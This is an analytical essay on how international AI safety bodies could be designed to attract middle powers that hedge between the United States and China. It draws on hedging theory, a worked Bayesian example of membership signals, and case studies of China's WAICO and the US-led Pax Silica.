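# Designing international AI safety bodies that hedging middle powers can join

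## Hedging states and what an AI safety body would do

An AI safety body is an international institution that assesses the risks of artificial intelligence, sets safety standards, tests AI models, or checks that states keep to agreed limits. It is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI counterpart would have trouble getting states to join and take part fully. The United States and China lead in AI and are rivals, and many other states depend on both for trade and technology, and often for weapons or investment too. These states avoid commitments that would tie them to one side. If a new body looks like an American or a Chinese project, they may stay away, or join and do as little as possible.

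How much this matters depends on what the body does, because its four possible jobs make very unequal demands on a member.

Scientific assessment requires the least from states that join. Experts review the research, debate it and publish an agreed account of what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A member state nominates scientists, comments on drafts and perhaps pays a modest fee, without giving up secrets or accepting limits.

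Standards are harder for hedging states to accept. A standard might specify how a developer tests a model before release, reports accidents, or protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Most international standards are voluntary, but they begin to affect trade when a government writes them into law or its purchasing rules. A standard that American products meet and Chinese products do not, or the reverse, then works as a trade barrier, so a state that buys from both countries has good reason to check the details.

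To find out whether a model will help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, testers need access to the model. A country with no leading developer can't provide that access, but it can offer staff, computers and knowledge of its own languages. The great powers are more likely than hedging states to be reluctant about shared testing. Washington may not want detailed results about misuse to reach a government close to Beijing, and Beijing may feel the same about governments close to Washington.

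Verification, which gives parties to an agreement confidence that the others are keeping it, is much more demanding. Suppose states had agreed to cap the computing power used to train a single model. The machines to be checked might be in a third country, a host state where others own or rent AI data centres. Whatever methods the inspectors used, the host state would have to admit them and hand over records about chips owned by an American or Chinese company. It would also have to face the consequences if the inspectors caught its main arms supplier or largest customer cheating.

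Whether a state would join an AI safety body depends on what the body would do. A government that is willing to send academics to a scientific panel may refuse to admit inspectors.

### What the two leaders hold, and what the others hold

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, comes mostly from American and Chinese companies. Training these systems takes vast amounts of compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems), the money to pay for it, and scarce researchers. Having one of these makes it easier to attract the others. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes how the superpowers dominate investment, data, frontier models and compute. It also discusses Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind for over $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss,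 though observers at the time saw it as a vote of confidence in British AI.

The leading AI states can suddenly change their policies toward the countries that depend on them. Under President Biden, the US government drew up a "diffusion framework" that sorted countries into three tiers and limited their imports of advanced chips by tier. It put India in the second tier and split the members of the European Union between tiers. The Trump administration then rescinded the framework. Leicht writes in *The Awareness Gap* that the immediate motive was an export deal with the United Arab Emirates that the old rule would have blocked, and complains that most of the affected governments barely reacted to either the framework or its repeal. Leicht also expects China to benefit from governments that react late, by offering to build their AI infrastructure quickly while locking them into Chinese suppliers.

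The states in this position are mostly middle powers, which have enough weight to influence international rules but not to set them alone. There is no agreed list of middle powers. For AI, Leicht suggests the G20 without the United States and China as a rough proxy, with Britain ahead of the rest. In *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, the Malaysian political scientist Kuik Cheng-Chwee distinguishes middle powers from "middle states", which are all the sovereign states caught between competing big powers. Middle powers are the middle states that can launch an initiative, get others to turn it into regular cooperation, and make that cooperation effective. By this definition, Laos is a middle state but hardly a middle power, though it still has a vote.

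Middle powers have some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract manufacturer of chips. Taiwan is an awkward case for any body that China might join, since Beijing does not accept it as a state. According to Chatham House, the UAE used its energy, capital and building sites to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme. Minerals are part of the same supply chain, so Pax Silica, the US-led group launched in December 2025, covers them along with chips and AI.

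Middle powers' markets are another source of leverage, though a blunt one. If a large part of the world regulated AI in ways that slowed its spread, developers would lose revenue that helps pay for the next generation of models. Leicht mentions this possibility, along with European restrictions on ASML's exports, as measures a left-behind country might try out of desperation. Middle powers also have the advantage of numbers in any organisation that gives each member one vote, since the United States and China have only two votes between them.

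Again, which of these assets matters depends on the body's job. A verification scheme needs the host states and the chip makers, but could work without most other countries. Assessment and standards need many countries to take part, because a developer can dismiss a standard that ten governments accept far more easily than one that a hundred accept.

### Two accounts of hedging

In finance, an investor hedges by taking a second position that gains if the first one loses. Scholars of international relations borrowed the word in the 2000s. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) recount in *Hedging as Risk Management* that these scholars wanted a name for what smaller states were doing after the Cold War, which the old vocabulary of alliance and submission described badly. Many of these states no longer faced a clear enemy, and they were unsure how the United States would use its unrivalled strength and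 what kind of power China would become.

Kuik, who has done more than anyone to shape the idea of hedging, describes it as "insurance-seeking alignment behavior" by a state that faces high stakes and high uncertainty. Such a state does three things at once. It keeps signalling that it takes no side, to avoid being dragged into a partner's war (entrapment) or left without a partner's help when it needs it (abandonment). It spreads its economic and strategic ties widely so that no single power can pressure it. And it adopts opposing measures, deferring to a power on one question and defying the same power on another, so that it has something to fall back on if relations sour.

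An earlier version of the theory sorts the measures into "returns-maximizing" and "risk-contingency" options, which Kuik says offset each other. Haacke's *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia* lists the options in each group. The returns-maximizing options are trading pragmatically, drawing the great power into regional institutions, and following its lead to a limited extent. The risk-contingency options are diversifying the economy, using diplomacy to stop any one power from dominating, and "indirect balancing", which means building up one's forces and defence partnerships without naming an enemy.

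Malaysia is the standard example. Its governments have long called the country "equidistant" between Washington and Beijing, but Kuik's *Explaining Hedging* shows that this balance holds only across the relationships as a whole, not within any particular field. Malaysia's defence ties with the United States are much closer than those with China, while its diplomatic and development ties with China are more varied than those with the United States.

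Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing Hedging*, think this definition is far too broad, because nearly every state in East Asia trades with China and takes some precautions. They argue that such behaviour should not count as hedging if it requires no sacrifice and forces no choice about security. They define hedging as signalling that leaves it ambiguous how far a smaller state shares a great power's security interests. Staying ambiguous lets a state keep freedom of action that it would lose by aligning, but it also means going without some of the protection that alignment brings. Treaty allies of the United States have mostly chosen to align already, and so have states with serious territorial disputes with China, because those disputes push them towards Washington.

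The two accounts disagree sharply about Vietnam. Both accept that in the 2010s it criticised China loudly over the South China Sea, deepened its defence ties with the United States, and built partnerships with Japan and India. In Haacke's summary of the literature, Kuik reads this record as heavy hedging, with substantial insurance alongside continued dealings with Beijing. Lim and Cooper read it as increasingly clear signals of alignment with Washington, so they don't count Vietnam as a hedger. The accounts also disagree about Malaysia and Thailand. The classifications below date from the 2010s, except Thailand's under the broad account, which is more recent.

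| State | Broad account (offsetting measures) | Narrow account (ambiguous security alignment) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Heavy hedger | Hedger |
| Indonesia | Heavy hedger | Hedger |
| Vietnam | Heavy hedger | Emerging US partner |
| Malaysia | Light hedger | Emerging US partner |
| Thailand | Hedger, though a US ally | Reserved US ally |
| Philippines | Moving towards light hedging under President Duterte | Resolute US ally |

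Brunei and Myanmar complete the narrow list. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian state that all the scholars Haacke compares count as a hedger, and he takes this disagreement as a sign that the concept is in trouble. If hedging covers every mixture between all-out resistance and all-out submission, it becomes a catch-all category. Haacke proposes treating hedging as a response to a risk, something that might go wrong, and balancing as a response to a threat that a government already recognises. He would look for three kinds of evidence: how leaders talk about the danger, whether their military preparations go beyond watchfulness to training for a specific war, and whether they have made clear whom they would turn to if the worst happened. A government that has already settled on its protector is not hedging, even if it trades heavily with the other side.

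That is a fair criticism of the broad account as a scientific tool, but the broad account is the better guide to who would join an AI safety body. Membership of such a body is not a military pact, and a government will weigh it against chip imports, investment, trade deals and votes elsewhere, all of which Lim and Cooper set aside. Malaysia and Vietnam would worry about the choice just as Indonesia would. A workable definition of hedging is therefore keeping useful ties with two rival powers, through partly offsetting commitments, because it is uncertain which will prevail or prove reliable. The narrow account is still useful as a reminder that acts which require no sacrifice reveal very little, so a third state's seat on a scientific panel is not evidence of anything if both powers sit on it too.

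No government admits to hedging. Officials prefer "independent", "non-aligned", "equidistant" or, in Thailand and Vietnam, "bamboo diplomacy". Kuik gives two reasons. Many people in foreign ministries think the word sounds two-faced, and a government that announces it is hedging against a country reveals its distrust of that country, which raises the risk the policy is meant to reduce. A body that offered a special category of membership for hedgers would get no applicants, so its charter would have to accommodate them under another name.

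### Hedging and its neighbours

Balancing and bandwagoning, two terms related to hedging, both describe taking sides. 9DASHLINE's *Southeast Asia deepens hedging amid Trump 2.0 turbulence* defines balancing as aligning with a third party to oppose a threat, and bandwagoning as aligning with the threat itself.

The Philippines has provided an example of balancing and a disputed example of bandwagoning within a few years. After China took control of Scarborough Shoal in 2012, President Benigno Aquino's government bought ships and aircraft, brought a legal case against China and signed an agreement in 2014 that let American forces rotate through the country again. The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* describes this balancing as an increasingly clear trade of autonomy for alignment. Aquino's successor, Rodrigo Duterte, set aside the tribunal ruling that the Philippines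 had won and courted Chinese money. Ann Marie Murphy, a scholar in Haacke's survey, calls this bandwagoning for profit. Kuik saw a shift towards light hedging instead, which seems the better description because the alliance with Washington survived.

Neutrality is a legal or declared status of staying out of other states' conflicts. Austria's constitutional law of 1955, for example, forbids the country from joining military alliances or allowing foreign bases on its soil. A state can be neutral without any of the offsetting that hedging involves, and it may have no great uncertainty to insure against.

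Non-alignment is a declared policy of staying out of great-power military blocs while still taking positions on issues. Its best-known institution is the Non-Aligned Movement. India has no treaty alliance with a great power, although it belongs to the Quad, a security grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia. When its relations with Washington soured under President Trump, India became more attached to its non-aligned policy and pursued its own détente with Beijing, but did not turn against the United States, according to the University of Maryland's *Indo-Pacific Allies Are Hedging, Not Balancing*. A non-aligned state can also hedge, as India does, but observers infer hedging from a government's conduct, whereas the government itself declares non-alignment.

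Indonesia is the clearest case of hedging because it passes both tests. It held joint naval exercises with China in the South China Sea in 2013 and 2014, then two with the US Navy in 2015 near the Natuna islands, in waters that China partly claims on its maps. In 2016 its navy turned down a Chinese suggestion of joint drills with Southeast Asian states. The Asan Forum expects similar limits on how far Indonesia will cooperate with the United States.

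### Chatham House's four options

In AI policy, "hedging" has taken on a somewhat different meaning. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, lists it as one of four strategies by which a middle power can gain more control over the AI it uses.

A country can specialise by making itself indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has done through ASML. But it has to guess today which part will matter in the 2030s, and then prevent a foreign takeover. Or it can align, committing to one superpower's technology in return for access and lower costs. The UAE is the model for this approach, and Chatham House stresses that it bargained from a position of strength. But an aligned state has few options if its patron's priorities change, and it loses access to the other camp's technology and markets.

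Sharing means pooling money, rules and bargaining power with similar states. The European Union has gone furthest, with joint supercomputers and a common AI law, but its members still depend overwhelmingly on American companies for cloud services and frontier models. The fourth option, hedging, means assembling a national system from several foreign suppliers and building at home only what the country cannot risk losing. Models with openly available weights make this easier, because local engineers can adapt them without relying on one vendor, though the work still takes a lot of skill. Purchasing rules have to require that products from rival suppliers work together, and a country can become dependent on one supplier through data formats and staff training without anyone deciding that it should. Chatham House also points to a diplomatic risk, since a state that buys American, Chinese and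 European systems may make all three suppliers suspicious.

The chosen examples of hedging are Japan and Singapore. Japan buys chips from Nvidia, rents American cloud services, works with the domestic firm SoftBank and pays for Japanese-language models. This is sensible diversification, but none of it involves China, and Japan is a treaty ally of the United States, so in diplomatic terms it is barely hedging. Chatham House classes the UAE as aligned because of its American data centres, while Kuik lists it among the US partners that hedge. Both can be right, since a state can commit its computing to one power and keep its diplomacy open. Designers of a safety body should therefore not assume that a state with many American chips will vote with Washington, or that it will be free to open its data centres to inspectors.

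### Whether hedging is still possible

All of this assumes that a position between the two powers remains available. Several writers in 2026 doubt it, for different reasons.

Chan (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, argues that "hedging" now describes only part of what middle powers do. Hedging requires two meaningfully opposed powers with space between them. Many governments now see risks from the Trump administration that resemble those from China, such as the use of market access to extract concessions. The opposite worry is that Washington and Beijing will come to terms and tacitly grant each other spheres of influence. In either case, a smaller state gains little by leaning first one way and then the other. Chan instead sees middle powers acting together to depend less on both. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for this at Davos in January 2026, the European Union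 concluded a trade agreement with India the same month, and the leaders of Japan and South Korea met four times in half a year.

As an objection to the terminology, this is weaker than it looks, because Kuik's definition always included wide diversification, and ties among middle powers are a form of it. The possibility of a deal between the two great powers is a more serious objection, and it applies fairly strongly to AI. An agreement to limit frontier AI could well begin as a bargain between Washington and Beijing, since they hold most of what it would limit. Having had no part in writing rules that inspectors might later enforce in its own data centres would then be a bigger problem for a hedging state than being made to choose a side.

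A second revision concerns America's allies. The University of Maryland paper describes Japan, Australia, South Korea and the Philippines as "allied hedgers". They have few doubts about the threat from China but are unsure about the United States as their protector, so they strengthen the alliance, build other partnerships and quietly refuse some American requests. In March 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, appeared to agree to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz while committing no forces. South Korea refused more openly, and in August President Trump substantially reduced joint military exercises with it. But all four have joined Pax Silica eagerly. They would not hesitate to join an American-backed AI body, though they might be slow to cooperate once inside.

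The deepest objection, which Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Strategic Choices for Middle Powers Navigating U.S.-China Competition* reports from the American scholar Jennifer Lind, is that the world is in effect bipolar, because only the United States and China have the full set of military, economic and technological capabilities. In her view, other states can spread their trade, but their security ultimately depends on an alignment they cannot postpone forever. Emma Ashford, also based in the United States, sees a fragmented world with room for flexible coalitions, and warns that American tariffs and coercion push partners to look elsewhere. The foundation's position is closer to Lind's. It thinks that neither full alignment with Washington nor equal distance from Washington and Beijing will last, and it recommends dealing with China while building defences against Chinese pressure.

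The available evidence comes from case studies. Korolev's *When Hedging Fails* compares five states and judges each by whether it kept its territory and its freedom to decide. Georgia under Mikheil Saakashvili and Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych tried to hedge between Russia and the West, and both countries suffered grave harm. Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines have hedged between China and the United States and so far have kept both their territory and their freedom to decide. Korolev argues that hedging is easy and mistakes do little harm while the course of the great powers' contest is uncertain. As the rivalry hardens, that uncertainty disappears, and the hedger then needs real protective options and prudent leaders, which Georgia and Ukraine lacked. Five cases chosen because their outcomes differed cannot prove a theory, and Korolev presents them only as a test of plausibility. They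 do count against the stronger claim that great-power rivalry rules out hedging, since three states have managed it under heavy pressure, although it became harder for them too.

Data from Southeast Asia support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Tang reproduces an index by Yuen Foong Khong and Joseph Chinyong Liow that runs from 0 (aligned with China) to 100 (aligned with the United States) and treats 45 to 55 as the hedging range. States shifted between the two periods it covers, but not all of them moved away from the middle. Singapore fell from 54 to 48 and stayed in the hedging range, while Vietnam rose from 41 to 45 and just entered it. Thailand, a US treaty ally, fell from 51 to 44 and now narrowly counts as aligned with China.

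The argument is most concrete in Malaysia, which signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025. The agreement contains what critics call "poison pill" provisions, which may let Washington end it if Malaysia draws too close to China. Some observers concluded that Malaysian neutrality was finished. Kuik (2026), in *Assessing Hedging in Trump 2.0*, concedes that staying neutral now costs more but holds that it is still possible as long as there is peace, a state can offset dependence in one sector with ties in another, and other countries are also active in the region. The first condition deserves the most attention because a war over Taiwan would end it immediately. Short of war, the pressure comes through clauses in agreements, so before Malaysia joined an AI safety body with Chinese members, its lawyers would have to check the body's charter against the US trade deal.

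## When joining a body is read as choosing a side

An alignment signal is what an observer infers about a state's loyalties from its decision to join a body, abstain or stay out. A government has only partial control over that inference. Lawyers can tell the Malaysian government whether a charter conflicts with its trade agreement, but not what officials in Washington and Beijing will conclude from its signature. The government might join to get training for its engineers and then find that others think it has changed sides.

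Observers can infer a lot about which side a country has chosen when it joins a body whose only other members are the sponsor's friends, but very little when nearly every country is a member. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how large the difference can be.

### How much a signature reveals

The numbers here are invented and serve only as an illustration. Imagine 100 states deciding whether to join a body that one great power sponsors. Thirty of them lean towards the sponsor and 70 do not, but an observer can't tell which are which. Of the 30 leaners, 90 percent join, which makes 27. Of the other 70, only 10 percent join, which makes 7. The body then has 34 members, 27 of them leaners, so an observer who knows only that a state has joined should think it a leaner with probability 27/34, or 0.79. Before the state joined, the figure was 0.30.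 Written as a formula:

P(leaner | member) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

If 70 percent of the other states join instead, they add 49 members to the same 27 leaners, and the probability falls to 27/76, or 0.36, barely above where it started. The sponsor and the charter are the same in both cases. The difference comes from the ratio between the two joining rates, which is 9 in the first case and about 1.3 in the second. If the rates were equal, observers would learn nothing about a state's leaning from its membership. So when many hedging states join early, each one's membership becomes weaker evidence that it has chosen a side.

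Broad membership also means that a hedger staying out to avoid attention will attract it, because most of the other states outside lean towards the sponsor's rival. Suppose that 20 of the 70 states lean towards the rival and never join, while the other 50 are hedgers. If 7 hedgers join, 63 states remain outside, and 32 percent of them lean towards the rival. If 49 hedgers join, only 21 states remain outside, and 95 percent of them lean towards the rival.

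It is hard to get many hedgers into the body when they join one at a time. The first to sign joins 27 leaners, and an observer will think it a leaner with probability 27/28, or 0.96. Each later hedger lowers that probability for all of them, but the first has to sign when it is highest. If hedgers will sign only when the probability of being taken for a leaner is at most one half, each needs 26 other hedgers to sign too. All 50 might be content to be members together and still stay out, because each is waiting for the rest. A sponsor can get around this by having many states sign on the same day, or by letting a signature take effect only once enough others have signed.

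Real observers know more than the observer in the model. They can guess Belarus's loyalties without seeing it sign anything, and a state with a long record of dealing with both sides can sign more freely because people already have an explanation for what it does. The model also leaves out punishment. A great power may penalise membership whatever it believes about the member's motives, and a hedger gains little from being correctly understood if it loses its chip imports anyway. A large membership gives some protection against punishment too, but for a different reason, which is that 49 countries are harder to punish than seven.

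### China's organisation in Shanghai

Two bodies created since late 2025 have tested this reasoning in practice. One is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the Chinese government proposed on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that no country had formally announced membership until almost a year later, when 29 signed together in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

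Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more signatories: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam the next day. The model would predict this pattern of a long wait followed by signatures in batches. The evidence is weak, because negotiating a treaty takes time and governments like ceremonies. Still, Indonesia and Malaysia had already signed by the time Brunei and Vietnam did, so neither newcomer had to explain its decision alone.

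WAICO's membership can be read in more than one way. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, lists 37 states. The list includes Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Iran, which an American official could reasonably call China's friends, or at least Washington's opponents. It also includes Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Senegal, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. No NATO member has joined, nor have Japan, South Korea or Australia. Joining can therefore still be read as siding with China, though less easily than if the hedging states had stayed out.

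China has also made it easy to join late. Its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*). Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, announced that China was the first to ratify, put the number of founding members at 38 and invited more countries to join (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). States that waited two weeks or more are therefore founding members just like those that signed on the first day. This lengthens the list of founders but also rewards waiting.

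If China was the first to ratify, the other 37 had signed without ratifying. A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification is ordinarily not bound by its main obligations until it ratifies. A hedging government can stay at that stage for years, having signed publicly in Shanghai while truthfully telling Washington that its parliament has not decided whether to ratify.

The rules that such a parliament would want to see are harder to establish. SESEC reports that the founding agreement opens membership to any state and provides for a Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. The Council can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer, and can set up working groups. SESEC refers readers to a published text of the agreement, but its own summary does not cover how the Council votes, who pays or how a member leaves. Neither do the announcements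 in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). SESEC adds that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the ceremony.

The rules on voting, funding and withdrawal matter most to a hedging state. Indonesia could block a statement aimed at the United States if the Council decides by consensus, but under majority voting the statement might carry Indonesia's name over its objection. If China pays for most of the Secretariat, observers will assume that China directs it. A state that can leave at short notice has made a smaller commitment than one that cannot, and it can say so to anyone who complains about its membership.

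Beijing presents WAICO as a service to poorer countries. Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South, and the foreign ministry describes it as independent, open to consultation among members and faithful to the UN Charter. Its first priority is to build members' AI skills through training, joint research and technical exchange. It is also meant to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's work. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch and, according to Xinhua, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His presence made it possible for hedging countries to describe their own attendance as support for the UN.

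SESEC is more cautious. It compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure finance abroad, and notes that most members have limited technical capacity. It leaves undecided whether openness will produce real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. That seems right for now, since WAICO has hardly begun to operate and has no record of decisions to examine. WAICO may well provide useful training and also spread Chinese standards, because engineers tend to keep using the systems they learned on.

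The founding agreement mentions safety among its aims, but none of the three priorities is to test models or check that anyone keeps to a limit. Because WAICO's members have given up almost nothing, it is good evidence of how governments think about joining but much poorer evidence of what they would accept from an AI safety body.

### Washington's three lists

Pax Silica's members are harder to count because the United States has asked its partners to sign three different texts, which news reports often treat as one.

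| Text | Opened for signature | Signatories | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Trusted supply chains, investment security, protection of sensitive technology |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | 35 | Light regulation, joint research, possible joint exports of AI systems |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Five working groups, protection against illicit transfers of technology |

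The first two totals come from ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), which distinguishes between them. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* shows how easily they are confused. It reports that Pax Silica had grown to 35 members, but also that Bahrain had signed the June statement without being admitted to Pax Silica. The difference is useful to a hedging state. Bahrain could express goodwill towards American AI policy without signing the text on protecting technology, but it loses that advantage if journalists, and then other governments, describe it as a full member.

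None of the texts is a treaty. The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a page or so of intentions. Its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", act together against dumping and other "non-market practices", and cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". It does not name China or forbid signatories from joining other organisations. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is milder. It promotes regulation that favours innovation and support for both open and closed models. It also has no exclusivity condition, which would require members to stay out of rival bodies.

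American officials have been more direct in speeches. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, said at the Hudson Institute that the United States must win the AI race, and that winning includes making American-led systems "the global default". He also argued that opponents use their control of supply chains to coerce other countries politically and treat those countries' dependency "as a leash". This is a real concern, since China has restricted mineral exports in its tariff war with Washington. But a hedging government that signs the mild text knows that Beijing has also heard the speech.

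In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission cites the need for resilient chip supplies and the opportunities for European business as its reasons for signing. Chinese critics are unpersuaded. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls the November signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argues that shutting China out will raise costs and deprive the signatories' companies of a market. This does not quite fit the San Francisco Declaration's text, which, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations and leaves any such measures to later decisions by the participants.

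Singapore, the Southeast Asian country most widely regarded as a hedger, was one of the seven original signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, together with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Israel. It also signed in San Francisco. This counts against the idea that hedgers never move first. The most likely explanation is that others could infer little about Singapore's loyalties from its signature. Singapore makes chips and depends on trade, so it would have wanted a voice in any group on chip supply chains, whoever sponsored it. A hedger with an obvious commercial reason to join can do so early without seeming to choose a side.

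Others have weaker commercial reasons to join. Members can take part in shared investments, and at the June summit Helberg promised a "Pax Pass" that would speed their AI-related cargo through Panama, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The State Department also announced in March that it planned to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund. In December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had provided or the department had spent. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which is sympathetic to the project's goals, finds few tangible results so far and warns that the project will lose relevance unless partners see clear benefits.

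Membership in Pax Silica also did not guarantee access to the best American models. The National reports that in the month of the June summit, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable access to its latest models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries, although their governments had signed a declaration in which partners "endeavor to provide access" to the full range of AI technology. When asked about this, a State Department representative said that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible goals. A hedging state could conclude that it might accept the suspicion that comes with membership and still have its citizens shut out along with other foreigners.

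### The letter that asked governments to choose

Until the summer of 2026, Washington took a relaxed line in public. Helberg had rejected a "purity test" for partners, and in June he emphasised Pax Silica's flexibility, according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). Then WAICO opened, and Kazakhstan signed it too, having just joined Pax Silica.

On 14 August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement, in a story carried in full by the Jerusalem Post. The drafters described a signature on the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and said a country could not combine it with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not mention China by name. An American official, speaking anonymously, said "you can't have it both ways".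 China's embassy in Washington replied that it opposed politicising trade and technology, and that such actions served nobody's interests.

*Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the framework is non-binding and that the letter would have added the obligation it lacks. The State Department was preparing to attach an exclusivity condition to a declaration that governments had signed without one. *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race* (Lazarus, 2026) notes that the addressees included Japan, Australia and South Korea. The warning was aimed at countries like Kazakhstan and had little effect on those three, since none of them had joined WAICO.

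The drafters wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing," and on the arithmetic above they have a point. If 70 percent of uncommitted states join, a sponsor learns almost nothing from a signature. An exclusivity condition drives many of them away, which makes membership a good test of loyalty again. In the illustration, it would move the body from the second case back to the first, reducing its membership from 76 to 34.

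Whether a body should accept losing countries that don't want to choose a side depends on its purpose. A group that shares advanced chips and coordinates export controls has reason to want a few reliable members, and it can fairly ask where the technology might end up if a partner also belongs to a Chinese organisation for spreading AI technology. An AI safety body that assesses risks or sets standards needs broad membership, so it gains nothing from sorting countries by loyalty.

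It remains unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not determine when it would go out or whether officials would change it first, and the department would not comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". Even if the letter was never sent, the leak could discourage governments from joining, because foreign ministries read Reuters. WAICO grew from 29 signatories to 37 in the two weeks after its launch, but had only 38 by early November. The leak may have deterred others, but it is just as possible that most of the governments that wanted to join had already done so.

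The draft wording also leaves a gap that designers could use, because it covers only initiatives that are "duplicative" and whose expectations conflict with Washington's. A body that tested models for dangerous capabilities would not duplicate a supply-chain group, and the objection would disappear if the United States were a member. But Washington would decide what counts as duplicative, and a hedging state could not appeal that decision to any court.

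### Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Indonesia and India

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and American officials celebrated it as the first member from Central Asia and a country with large reserves of the minerals that advanced technology needs. On 16 July its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The next day, also in Shanghai, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and, according to Xinhua, said WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI. As of mid-August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to be in both Pax Silica and WAICO.

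This is hedging in Kuik's sense. A state that truly leaned to one side would hardly have signed the other's text, so the two signatures together suggest that Kazakhstan leans to neither. Officials in Washington were still alarmed. The anonymous official asked how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology system while signing up for a Chinese initiative with "a competing vision for AI", though the official did not accuse Kazakhstan of siding with China. They had evidently wanted the June signature to mean more than that Kazakhstan would sell them its minerals.

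Kazakhstan's minerals give it some protection, because expelling it would hurt the supply chains that Pax Silica exists to secure. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but that proves little, because more than a dozen other members and the EU as a body did not sign either.

Uzbekistan took the opposite route, joining WAICO as one of its 29 original signatories and then seeking a place in Pax Silica. The order matters because Washington had already admitted Kazakhstan when the problem arose and would have had to expel it, whereas it can keep Uzbekistan waiting. If the United States admits Uzbekistan while it remains in WAICO, other hedgers will conclude that the August draft was a bluff. If it requires Uzbekistan to leave WAICO as a condition of entry, they will know that the exclusivity condition is real, even without a letter.

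Indonesia has joined only WAICO, but it also has an obligation to consult the United States about digital pacts. The requirement comes from a trade agreement that followed tariff negotiations led by Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, who also signed in Shanghai. A consultation clause is weaker than an exclusivity condition because Indonesia keeps the right to sign, but Washington hears about the plan early and can threaten consequences before the decision is public. The clause also makes joining an international body an issue in a bilateral trade relationship where Indonesia is much the smaller party.

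The clause's reach will depend on what counts as a digital pact. WAICO deals mainly in training and technical exchange, so Indonesia has a decent argument that the founding agreement isn't one. The argument would be weaker for an AI safety body whose standards affected which models Indonesia could buy or how data crossed its borders. Designers could reduce this difficulty by putting such rules in separate agreements that members may join later, rather than in the founding charter. Encouragingly, Malaysia signed the WAICO agreement on the first day, despite the "poison pill" provisions in its own trade agreement with the United States.

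India made the reverse choice, joining Pax Silica and staying out of WAICO. It signed the Declaration in February 2026 on the sidelines of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*, and it signed the San Francisco text in November. An observer using only the two membership lists would put India firmly in the American camp.

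Few people who follow India would read its decisions as choosing a side, given its non-aligned policy and recent détente with Beijing. India also has obvious reasons of its own for both decisions. It needs advanced chips and has little wish to raise the standing of an organisation that China leads. Signing at a summit it was hosting also helped it look like a convener. Observers already had a settled view of India, so one American commitment did not change it much. Smaller states with less familiar records would probably not get the same benefit of the doubt.

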